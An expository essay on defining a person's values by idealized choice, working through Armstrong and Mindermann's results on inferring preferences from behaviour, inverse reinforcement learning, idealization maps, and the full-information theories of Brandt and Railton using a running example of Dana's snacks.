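# Defining values by idealized choice, and whether this assumes a rational planner

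## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person values

An idealized-choice definition equates what a person values with what that person would choose under better conditions, such as having all the relevant facts and making no mistakes in reasoning. Moral philosophers have used such definitions to say what is good for someone. Economists have used them to judge policies when people's actual choices look mistaken, and AI researchers have used them to specify what an AI system should aim at on a person's behalf. In all three fields, people's actual choices are evidence of what they value, but those choices also reflect errors, and the choices alone do not show which parts come from values and which from error.

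AI researchers face this difficulty in value learning, the task of working out what a person values from evidence such as behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for goals that would make a person's recorded actions sensible. Economists independently developed much the same mathematics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and describes their shared premise that people act to maximize some expected reward. Methods based on this premise can be very useful. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

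Methods that infer a person's values from behaviour need some assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without one, even a complete record of behaviour fits any values.

### Policies, rewards and planners

Dana drinks a coffee at four every afternoon and lies awake most nights. One friend thinks she cares more about sleep than coffee but fails to connect the coffee with her bad nights. Another thinks she likes coffee enough to accept the bad nights. Both friends would predict that she will drink coffee at four tomorrow, so seeing her do it would not show which of them is right.

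Armstrong and Mindermann describe such disagreements with three terms. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a complete description of what an agent would do in every situation. Dana's includes what she would do on afternoons when the machine is broken or somebody offers her tea. A *reward function*, $R$, gives each action in each situation a numerical score, here between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent values. A *planner*, $p$, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner accounts for all of the agent's skill and error. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy that collects the most reward, and a forgetful or short-sighted one returns a worse policy.

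A planner–reward pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ when $p(R) = \pi$. Dana's friends have proposed two different pairs that are both compatible with what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann then assume the best case for the observer, who knows $\pi$ in full, including what Dana would do in situations she will never meet. The observer can already predict every action, so more observation would not resolve any ambiguity that remains.

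Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function meets this condition. Dana's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving coffee, hating it, or being indifferent to it and wanting something unrelated. The second half of the theorem is that for any planner that can produce $\pi$, some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only those planners that could never have produced it.

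Armstrong's blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* made the point informally with a simple machine that presses one button over and over. When an outsider presses a switch, the machine moves to a second button, and when the outsider presses the switch again, it moves back. An observer who knows the machine's whole program still cannot tell whether its goal is to press the first button and the outsider is interfering, whether its goal is to press the second button, or whether each press of the switch changes its goal.

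### Pairs that fit any behaviour

A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and an observer might hope to set it aside as a freak. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy whatever, and call them degenerate:

- The *indifferent* planner returns $\pi$ for every reward function. They pair it with a reward of zero everywhere.
- The *greedy* planner returns, in each situation, the action with the highest immediate reward. They pair it with $R_\pi$, which gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.
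- The *anti-greedy* planner returns the action with the lowest immediate reward. They pair it with $-R_\pi$.

The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both halves reversed, and the same trick works on any pair. Define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$: it treats every reward function as if it were the opposite one. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Under the planner–reward symmetry, reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged, so an observer cannot distinguish the original pair from the reversed one by behaviour alone. Someone who wants $R$ and pursues it with ordinary human competence acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite of $R$ and fails in a matching way.

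Every compatible pair predicts the same actions, so the choice between them doesn't matter for prediction. It does matter once an AI system takes the reward function from one pair and maximizes it. Suppose the system orders Dana's drinks for her and her first friend is right.

| Planner | Reward function | What the system orders at four |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Sleep counts for more than coffee | Decaf |
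| Short-sighted, reversed | Sleeplessness counts for more than going without coffee | A double espresso |
| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Anything; all orders score the same |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever Dana does | Her usual coffee |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever Dana does | Anything except her usual coffee |

Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem with one in physics. If a theory says that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires, no observation can change the odds between that theory and Einstein's. This doesn't matter in practice, because an engineer can calculate with either. Observation also can't change the odds between two planner–reward pairs that fit the same behaviour, but an AI system that picks the wrong pair will act differently. A commenter on the post gave an example. It seems natural to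 say that a person who drinks too much coffee is making a mistake. But people who tried heroin would afterwards behave as though they wanted it, so a system could equally conclude that people want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it.

### The milder ambiguity of a rational agent

Researchers knew long before 2017 that behaviour does not uniquely determine reward, but they considered a smaller ambiguity because they took the planner as given. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an agent that the observer knows to be optimal, and divided the remaining ambiguity into two kinds.

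Representational unidentifiability comes from the choice of units. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same choices as scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every possible environment, so it doesn't matter which set an algorithm reports. A constant reward function also fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Experimental unidentifiability is more serious, because two different reward functions may favour the same actions in the one environment the observer sees. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can choose the environments can remove this second kind, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically.

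Rawat and Rust report similar findings for agents whose choices look partly random. In a single environment, the logarithm of each action's probability is always a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly, whatever the true reward function is. They cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to an additive constant.

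These experiments do not remove the planner–reward symmetry. Dana's reversed pair gives the right prediction in every environment, because a reversed planner is defined without reference to any environment. Experiments can distinguish between reward functions only after the observer has assumed a planner, and how well they do so depends on the planner assumed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes this dependence precise for an agent that is still learning. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall from the best strategy approaches zero over time, the observer can recover the agent's favourite action in each state but, in general, nothing more. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely, the observer can bound the error of the whole reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification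 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise works out the remaining ambiguity separately for each of three assumed kinds of policy.

Intervening on the person, and not just watching, helps in some cases. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, modelled a user who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates, while an observer sees only the choices. A user with a static bias perceives a success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$. An option that succeeds with probability $\mu$ then looks to that user like one that succeeds with probability

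$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

With $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.2$, an option that works half the time looks to the biased user as if it works 55 per cent of the time. An unbiased user with the same starting beliefs, in a world where the option does work 55 per cent of the time, makes the same choices with the same probabilities, so even a very long record of choices does not change the observer's odds between the two users. Confirmation bias is easier to detect because it depends on what the user already believes. If the observer makes a favourite option fail enough times in a row, the unbiased user abandons it and the biased one carries on. But the observer starts with a model of each type of user and already knows which one to call biased, so the experiment can show which model fits a person but not what counts as an error.

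### How much an AI system could lose

One might hope that an AI system ignorant of the true reward function could at least play safe. A result that Armstrong and Mindermann borrow limits that hope. Let $\sigma$ be the system's own policy, $V_R^{\sigma}(s)$ the total reward it can expect from situation $s$ if $R$ is the true reward function, and $V_R^{*}(s)$ the most that any policy could expect. The regret of $\sigma$ is the difference,

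$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R)(s) = V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\sigma}(s),$$

and for every $\sigma$,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R)(s) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\sigma', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma', R)(s).$$

Whatever the system does, its regret under at least one candidate reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any candidate.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Suppose that, under the reward function with the widest gap between the best policy and the worst, the best earns 10 and the worst earns 0. If the system's policy earns 7, its regret is 3. Under the reversed reward function, the best possible total is 0 and the system's policy earns −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 for any policy, so hedging can lower the larger one to 5 but no further.

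Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for an agent whose reward sensor may be wrong in unknown ways. In their example, a household robot gets maximum reward readings whenever it stands in the shower, perhaps because the water short-circuits the sensor. If the robot bakes cakes instead, it has to consider that the cake readings are the faulty ones. An unknown planner distorts the evidence about a person's values in much the same way as an unknown fault distorts a sensor's readings. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, one referee of an earlier draft thought the two theorems were so similar that the paper should put less weight on its own version and more on its result about simplicity.

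The bound is a worst case over every reward function the theorem allows, including the lighthouse one. It doesn't measure how likely a bad outcome is, and it doesn't apply to an observer who has good reason to rule out most of those functions. The remaining question is where an observer could get such a reason.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

Scientists also face endless hypotheses that fit their data, and they deal with most of them by preferring simple ones. In Bayesian terms, the observer needs to know how probable the behaviour is given a reward function, which is

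$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and this has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, the prior probability of each planner. A general rule that simpler pairs are more probable would supply it without anyone having to say what rationality is.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates an object. They prove two things.

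The first result is that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. Two short additions turn the shortest program for any compatible pair, sensible or not, into a program for the indifferent pair. One applies the planner to the reward function, which yields $\pi$. The other wraps $\pi$ up as an indifferent planner and attaches a reward of zero. The indifferent pair's program is therefore at most a small constant $c$ longer than that of the simplest pair. Similar wrappers produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The second result is that any pair and its reverse differ in complexity by at most $c$, since a short program can add the two minus signs that turn one into the other.

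Both proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these wrappers are short. They need some such condition because a language could be designed so that the single symbol 0 stood for the sensible account of Dana and every rival account took millions of symbols. What makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

The theorems show only that the pairs are near-minimal in length, so one may still be shorter than another. The NeurIPS referee raised a related worry about the earlier draft, that if the constant is large, so many pairs count as "simplest" that membership in the set means little. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's probability. If the sensible pair happened to be the shortest and its reverse were ten bits longer, the prior would favour the sensible pair by about a thousand to one. But this would be a strange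 foundation for a claim about Dana, because the result could change with the choice of programming language and no observation of her could ever correct it. A language built around minimizing costs, for example, may well make the reversed pair the shorter of the two.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is *not* among the simplest, and they support this in three ways. First, a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about error. In one experiment, people who had just thought about digits of their social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of their planners would have to specify the size of this effect and explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people's judgements about rationality vary. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagree about the rational answer in the Allais paradox, a puzzle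 about choosing between gambles, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. Any sensible pair therefore reflects choices that other reasonable judges would have made differently, and each choice takes extra information to specify. Third, philosophers and economists have searched for a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

These arguments show that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than its rivals, because Dana's behaviour is complicated too. If her brain pursues something like a reward function using something like a biased planner, the sensible pair could be the shortest description of her behaviour, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer programs that contain it. The history of the universe also has degenerate descriptions ("there are no laws, and the following list of events occurs"),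 and few physicists lose faith in simplicity because of them. Failure to find the laws of physics quickly also does not show that they are not simple.

A partial answer is that a sensible pair determines both Dana's behaviour and how far each of her actions falls short of what she wants. For the degenerate pairs, that shortfall is the same in every situation. A program for the sensible pair must therefore contain enough information to produce both, and it will be longer than a program for the behaviour alone unless a short program can compute her errors from her behaviour. Nobody has found such a program, which is evidence that none exists but not proof. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, make a similar point using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They state that $H(R, p) > H(\pi)$, so an observer who has learned everything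 about a policy still has something left to learn about the pair. However, that inequality concerns the observer's uncertainty and does not by itself establish which program is shortest.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if running time counts as well as length, the indifferent pair still does well, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity fails because the indifferent pair's reward function is zero, which is as simple as possible. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in some situations with the greedy pair in the rest could still meet this requirement.

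The case against simplicity does not depend on the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, a simplicity rule would lead the observer to a degenerate pair. If it is false, the rule may favour the sensible pair, by a margin that depends partly on notation. Even then, the observer would need another reason to think that the simplest description of a brain is also the right account of what the person wants.

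### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge one another's values and mistakes, and they often agree. The theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. They are premises about what counts as valuing something or making an error, and no observation of behaviour could establish them. The blog post *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that distinguish between pairs generating the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the need for them as a case of David Hume's point that no description of what is the case settles what ought to be.

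Some normative assumptions are so ordinary that nobody states them. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and is not having a good time. Another is that people who say they regret something are usually telling the truth. When programmers correct an "obvious" error in the data, they may build such assumptions into a system without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong compare these assumptions to the labelled examples that a learning algorithm needs before it can make sense of unlabelled ones. They think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand.

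Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people are rational apart from random noise. This is also a normative assumption, and so are its refinements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on training AI systems from human ratings, describes methods that adjust a number, $\beta$, for how rational each rater is, but someone has to decide what $\beta$ measures. Evidence about a person's internal mental processes might replace some of these assumptions, as a poker example in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix suggests, but only for an observer who already knows what the parts of those processes mean.

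Defining values by idealized choice seems to replace this open-ended list with a single principle. Under this definition, Dana values whatever she would choose to drink at four if she knew the facts about caffeine and thought clearly. If she would choose decaf, she values decaf, and her daily coffee is an error. But Gorman and Armstrong count rules for idealizing a person's preferences among the normative assumptions. Someone has to decide which facts Dana gets and what counts as thinking clearly, and "thinking clearly" sounds much like "having a rational planner". This leaves open whether the definition merely assumes a rational planner, and whether it removes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found or moves it into the choice of ideal conditions.

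## What an idealized-choice definition assumes, stated formally

Dana's coffee involves caffeine, habit and sleep, so it is hard to see how much each assumption matters. A simpler example has two situations and two options. A trolley with cake and fruit comes round Dana's office. She takes cake when she is hungry and fruit when she is calm, having just had lunch. An observer who has watched this for years can predict every choice.

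### Four accounts of the same choices

Suppose that in each state Dana prefers one of the two options and picks either that option or the other. There are then four possible reward functions and four possible planners, which combine into sixteen planner–reward pairs, four of which fit her choices.

| Account | Wants when hungry | Wants when calm | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit lover | Fruit | Fruit | Picks wrongly when hungry |
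| Cake lover | Cake | Cake | Picks wrongly when calm |
| Changer | Cake | Fruit | None |
| Contrarian | Fruit | Cake | Picks wrongly every time |

The planner–reward symmetry appears here twice. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the fruit-lover account gives the cake-lover account, and doing the same to the changer account gives the contrarian account.

If the observer starts by giving all sixteen pairs the same probability, Dana's first hungry choice eliminates eight of them and her first calm choice eliminates four more. Each of the remaining four then has probability 1/4. All four predict every later choice with certainty, so after any further data $D$ Bayes' rule gives

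$$P(\text{account} \mid D) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac14}{4 \times \left(1 \times \tfrac14\right)} = \tfrac14.$$

The problem doesn't depend on Dana being so regular. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models people who compare two options with limited attention, such as the raters whose judgements companies use to train AI systems. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other is

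$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better the first option is by the standard the person would apply after taking in all the relevant information, $\beta \ge 0$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default pull such as habit. If hungry Dana takes cake over fruit four times in five, the odds are 4 to 1 and $\ell \approx 1.39$. With $\beta = 1$, cake could be better by 1.39 with no default pull, or fruit could be better by 1 with a default pull of 2.39 towards cake. Both explanations predict that Dana will keep taking cake four times in five. Xing proves that, for any values and any levels of attention, some defaults fit the observed choices, so we cannot recover $\Delta$ from more observations of this kind alone.

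### Choosing which state to trust

Now suppose the observer assumes that Dana picks what she wants when she is calm. This rules out the cake-lover and contrarian accounts, but not the changer account, because Dana could choose well when calm and still want cake when hungry, and be right to take it. To be left with only the fruit-lover account, the observer must also assume that Dana wants the same thing in both states.

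Defining her values as "what she would choose if she were calm" therefore requires two premises, that her calm choices are authoritative and that their result also applies when she is hungry. The second premise assumes that her preferences are context-independent, meaning that they do not change with features of the situation that someone has judged irrelevant. Both premises are normative, since all four accounts predict the same behaviour.

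An observer who instead trusts the choices Dana makes when hungry, and still assumes that her wants are constant, concludes that she is a cake lover. That could be right, because calm Dana may take fruit out of worry about what her colleagues think, and hunger may make her stop caring.

Researchers who study choice have proposed other ways to decide which preferences count. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) holds that when people choose now for later, the relevant preferences are the ones they will have when the consequences arrive. This suggests that Dana should order cake for hungry afternoons and fruit for calm ones, as the changer account also suggests. *Beyond revealed preference* (Bernheim and Rangel) proposes a criterion that never overrules a choice. Roughly, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when the first is available. Dana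 sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes the reverse, so neither is better by this criterion.

Even "calm" can describe several conditions. Read and van Leeuwen asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack for delivery a week later, then let them choose again on the day. In one group of 50, who made both choices just after lunch, 26 per cent chose an unhealthy snack in advance and, judging by how many changed their minds, about 70 per cent took one on the day. Their appetite was much the same both times, but the delay was different. Someone who defines values by calm choice must therefore also specify whether the choice made a week ahead or the one made on the day counts.

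Psychologists might be able to find out whether hunger changes what people want or causes them to err. March and Gluth (2025), in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, had 70 people choose between tasty and healthy foods, once when hungry and once after a protein shake, and tracked their eye movements. Hungry participants chose the tasty food more often. In the model that fitted best, they gave taste more weight relative to health and discounted health information more heavily when they weren't looking at it.

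The first change looks like a new want and the second like an error, but either could be the other. Hunger might make people give taste too much weight by mistake, and a person who has stopped caring about nutrition has no reason to keep the label in mind. In *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, March, Ting and colleagues (2026) also found no sign that hunger made the same participants more impatient for book vouchers or more selfish in dividing money with a charity. This is some evidence against hunger clouding judgement in general, but it helps less with the cake, because a mistake confined to food would produce the same pattern as a new want confined to food.

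### The idealization map

The same structure appears in any idealized-choice definition. Let $\pi$ be the person's actual policy. An *idealization map* $I$ turns $\pi$ into the policy of an *idealized chooser*, an improved version of that person. Let $r$ be the fully rational planner, with a fixed rule such as alphabetical order for settling ties. Under the definition, a reward function $R$ represents the person's values exactly when

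$$r(R) = I(\pi).$$

This equation assumes only that the idealized chooser plans rationally. The person's actual planner does not appear in it, so the actual person may make any errors.

In Dana's case, each of the four accounts corresponds to a simple map.

| What the map does to Dana's choices | Idealized choice when hungry | Idealized choice when calm | Account it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the calm choice into both states | Fruit | Fruit | Fruit lover |
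| Copies the hungry choice into both states | Cake | Cake | Cake lover |
| Changes nothing | Cake | Fruit | Changer |
| Swaps every choice | Fruit | Cake | Contrarian |

This notation implies that two people who would behave alike in every situation have the same idealized version. If idealization also depends on how a person's brain works, $I$ can take a full description of the person as its input instead. This change would leave the next two results unchanged and make the condition in the third easier to meet, because a full description may contain information that behaviour doesn't reveal.

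At most one of $R$ and $-R$ can satisfy the definition, unless the person is indifferent between everything they could do. Suppose both satisfied it. Then $r(R) = I(\pi) = r(-R)$, so one policy would be optimal for both. But reversing a reward function changes the sign of every policy's total reward, so the best policy for $R$ is the worst for $-R$. A policy can be both best and worst only if all policies have the same total reward, which means the person is indifferent between them.

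The symmetry remains, since $-r(-R) = r(R)$. If we imagine an idealized chooser who perfectly pursues the worst outcome, we can still recover $-R$. The definition excludes this by stipulating that the idealized chooser uses $r$ and not $-r$, and in this sense it does assume a rational planner.

Idealized choices don't distinguish between reward functions that share an optimal policy. Dana's idealized choice of fruit doesn't show whether fruit is slightly or much better than cake. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that this ambiguity is harmless when the only aim is to compute an optimal policy. It would matter if an AI system had to weigh Dana's fruit against its price, unless the idealized chooser's policy covered that choice too.

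**Every reward function is the output of some map.** Choose any $R$, and let $I$ send every policy to $r(R)$. Then $I(\pi) = r(R)$, so $R$ represents the person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem uses the same trick, but with a planner that ignores its input instead of a map.

A map whose output doesn't depend on the person is hardly an idealization, but requiring that dependence doesn't solve the problem. Let $I$ swap $\pi$ and $r(R)$ and leave every other policy unchanged. This map always sends different policies to different policies, and it still yields $R$ for Dana.

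So someone must supply the map before the equation can determine a person's values, and even then it can't distinguish between reward functions that share an optimal policy. This replaces the choice among planner–reward pairs with a choice among maps. That could still be an improvement, because people may have good reasons to trust informed choices over uninformed ones but no direct way to compare planners. But those reasons must come from outside the equation and the behaviour.

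**Only some planners have a correcting map.** Suppose there is a fact about what a person values that an idealization can get right or wrong. (A defender who thinks the ideal choice constitutes the value would reject this.) Let $p$ be the person's actual planner. A map corrects $p$ if it recovers the optimal policy whatever the person happens to value:

$$I(p(R)) = r(R) \quad \text{for all } R.$$

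Such a map exists if and only if $p$ never gives the same policy for two reward functions with different optimal policies. If $p(R_1) = p(R_2)$ but $r(R_1) \ne r(R_2)$, the map would have to send one policy to two different policies. If no such pair exists, the map can send each $p(R)$ to $r(R)$ and all other policies anywhere. Skalse and colleagues prove the general principle behind the "only if" direction, that if two reward functions produce the same data, nothing computed from those data can distinguish them.

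Whether a map can correct an error depends on how much information the error destroys, which can differ from how much harm it does. Suppose hunger makes Dana pick the opposite of what she wants. She chooses badly whenever she is hungry, but a map that swaps her hungry choices corrects this perfectly. Now suppose hunger makes her take the cake whatever she wants. No map corrects this planner for all reward functions, because a Dana who wants fruit whether hungry or calm behaves exactly like a Dana who wants cake when hungry and fruit when calm, and the two need different corrections.

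Assuming that Dana's wants are the same in both states, however, makes the cake-grabbing planner correctable. Only two rankings are then possible. A Dana who wants fruit takes it when calm, and a Dana who wants cake never takes fruit, so copying the calm choice into the hungry state gives the right answer for both.

Even when a correcting map exists, someone has to identify it. The map that swaps Dana's hungry choices works if she errs when hungry. If she is really a cake lover who errs when calm, the same map gives fruit in both states, when she wants cake in both. Choosing between this map and one that swaps her calm choices requires knowing her planner, which cannot be inferred from her behaviour.

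*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates this difficulty and describes a way around it by studying people in tasks where the researcher already knows the reward. Milliken and Hollinger, for instance, estimated people's driving skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is bad. This can work well for driving, but it replaces an assumption about the planner with one about the reward function, and few people would find an assumption about Dana's snacks as obvious as the one about obstacles. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would amount to answering many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

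### Why this differs from assuming that people are rational

Assuming that a person's actual behaviour is rational means assuming $r(R) = \pi$, the special case in which the idealization map changes nothing. For Dana, this yields the changer account, in which she wants cake when hungry and fruit when calm, and has never made a mistake.

The greedy pair's reward function is chosen to make a person's policy optimal, whatever that policy is, so every bias counts as a preference. If Dana always took whatever was nearest to her hand, she would count as valuing nearness.

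*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person on a grid who looks at most four steps ahead. The person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond those four steps. An observer who assumes the person is rational apart from random noise concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the smaller one. In the paper's simulations, this kind of wrong assumption about the planner harmed the observer's inferences far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did.

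The idealized-choice definition can avoid this result because its map is allowed to change the person's choices. The two assumptions can even contradict each other. If calm choices are authoritative and Dana's wants are constant, then she errs whenever she takes cake, so her actual behaviour cannot be rational.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, derive the same conflict for economics. They use "frame" for a feature of a decision, such as which option is the default, that affects people's choices but not their preferences. In their example, 40 per cent of customers let an internet company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent do when they have to opt out to refuse. If choices always revealed preferences, and preferences did not depend on the frame, the two figures would be equal. Goldin and Reck keep the second premise but weaken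 the first, so that a choice reveals a person's preference only if that person would choose the same way under both frames.

### Three questions for any definition

An idealized-choice definition has to supply an idealization map, and three questions help to show what has gone into it:

1. Which conditions does the definition favour?
2. What makes a choice in those conditions authoritative?
3. What carries the result to other conditions?

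An answer to the first question must be specific enough to settle cases like the Amsterdam snacks, where people in the same calm state chose differently a week apart.

We can answer the second question by defining "calm" as "in whatever state Dana chooses well". Her calm choices are then authoritative by definition, but nobody can identify one without first knowing what she values. If "calm" instead means "within an hour of lunch", we can identify a calm choice by checking the time, but we need a further argument to show that Dana chooses well after lunch. She might be wrong about the fruit, or about what cake does to her health, in every state. Goldin and Reck acknowledge a similar limit to their own rule, which fails when people make the same mistake under every frame.

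The third question is easy to overlook because the premise involved often looks like a technicality. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares two ways of eliciting what something is worth to a person, offering a choice and asking for a valuation. Its model explicitly assumes "stable preferences" across the two methods. Under this assumption, the results of one of the paper's analyses imply that choices are noisier than valuations. Without it, part of the difference in results could come from people having different preferences under the two methods.

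Whether it is reasonable to assume constant wants depends on what changes between the conditions. Goldin and Reck mention a person who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. Hardly anyone would call either choice a mistake, so the season is not a frame. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the opposite extreme, in which someone uses drugs or brain surgery, for example, to control a person's behaviour in half of all situations. One could describe the victim as rational throughout, with wants that changed after the takeover. They think any reasonable observer would consider those new wants very unlikely and conclude that the person's values stayed the same while someone else overrode them. Hunger is less ordinary than a change of season and much less drastic than surgery, and whether Dana's cake is an error depends on which it more closely resembles.

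## The fully informed adviser in moral philosophy

Dana may take the cake without knowing how it will affect the rest of her afternoon. A natural way to find out what she values is to give her the facts and see what she then wants. Henry Sidgwick considered this idea in 1874, according to a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author. He described a person's future good as what that person would desire now if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every available action. Later philosophers developed the idea into full-information accounts, which define a person's good as what they would want with complete information. Two of the most detailed accounts give rationality very different roles.

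### Desires that survive the facts

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy. The person confronts the desire with relevant information by "repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". Only facts and logic may influence the desire, so nobody praises or scolds the person during the procedure. Something is then good for a person, roughly, if they would want it afterward.

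Brandt thinks many desires come from accidental associations formed in childhood. Suppose Dana's grandmother gave her cake whenever she was upset, and hunger now makes her want cake because of that association. If she vividly pictures the sluggish hour after the cake each time she thinks of eating it, the association may weaken. Brandt would call her desire rational if it survives many rounds of this, and irrational if it fades.

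This is a causal process. Dana never has to conclude that she ought to want something else, and an observer could record the outcome without any opinion about how she should reason. The book chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects to the test for this reason. It argues that Brandt has described conditioning rather than deliberation, so his test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. But a purely causal test looks like an advantage to anyone who hopes to define values without assuming a rational planner.

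The test still makes two assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. One is in the word "desire". Brandt understands a desire as a motivational state that makes a person more inclined to do whatever seems likely to bring about its object. Someone who reliably acted to prevent an outcome would not desire it in this sense, so this definition excludes the reversed planner before the therapy starts.

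The other assumption concerns relevance. For Brandt, a fact is relevant if awareness of it would change the person's desire. Suppose that vividly imagining what happens to a pear in her stomach puts Dana off pears for good. The picture is accurate and it changes her desire, so by his test her desire for pears is irrational. Counting only facts about what it is like to eat a pear seems sensible, but it requires a judgement about which facts *ought* to affect her, and the causal process doesn't supply that judgement.

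### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Informed people also have different needs from uninformed ones. In an example from crazy88 and the co-author, someone who wants to see a film should look up the showtimes, but a fully informed version of that person already knows them and has no wish to look. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, deals with this by making the informed person an adviser. He imagines an actual person, A, being given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. The result is A+, whose instrumental rationality, or skill in choosing means to ends, has no defects. What matters is what A+ would want A to want if he were to find himself in A's position, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

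Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this, as well as how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids and how quickly they would help. He would therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids, which are good for Lonnie even though Lonnie wants milk.

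Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances, not the adviser's wants, make clear liquids good for Lonnie. Those facts also explain the adviser's wants. He compares this with radioactive decay. If a sample of uranium has an objective one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate, an ideally informed physicist will put the probability at one in five, but the physicist's opinion doesn't explain the decay.

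Lonnie can even learn what to drink without an adviser. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, drinks several bottles and wakes up feeling better. After a few more trips like this, he has learned to want clear drinks when he is ill. Railton takes such learning as a sign that objective interests help to explain why people's wants change as they do. But this reading assumes that Lonnie is trying to feel better. A traveller who wanted to feel ill, but reliably learned to do the opposite of what would make him ill, would also end up buying 7-Up.

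In another 1986 paper, *Facts and Values*, Railton requires the adviser to be "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". His definition therefore includes a standard of good reasoning, whereas Brandt had let psychology determine the result. The three questions from the previous section clarify the difference.

| Question | Brandt | Railton |
|---|---|---|
| Which conditions does the definition favour? | Repeated, vivid exposure to the available relevant facts | Complete knowledge, unlimited imagination and faultless instrumental reasoning |
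| What makes the result authoritative? | The desire survives the exposure | The adviser makes no mistakes |
| What carries the result back to the actual person? | An assumption that the wants of the treated person also fit the untreated one | The adviser considers what to want in the actual person's place |

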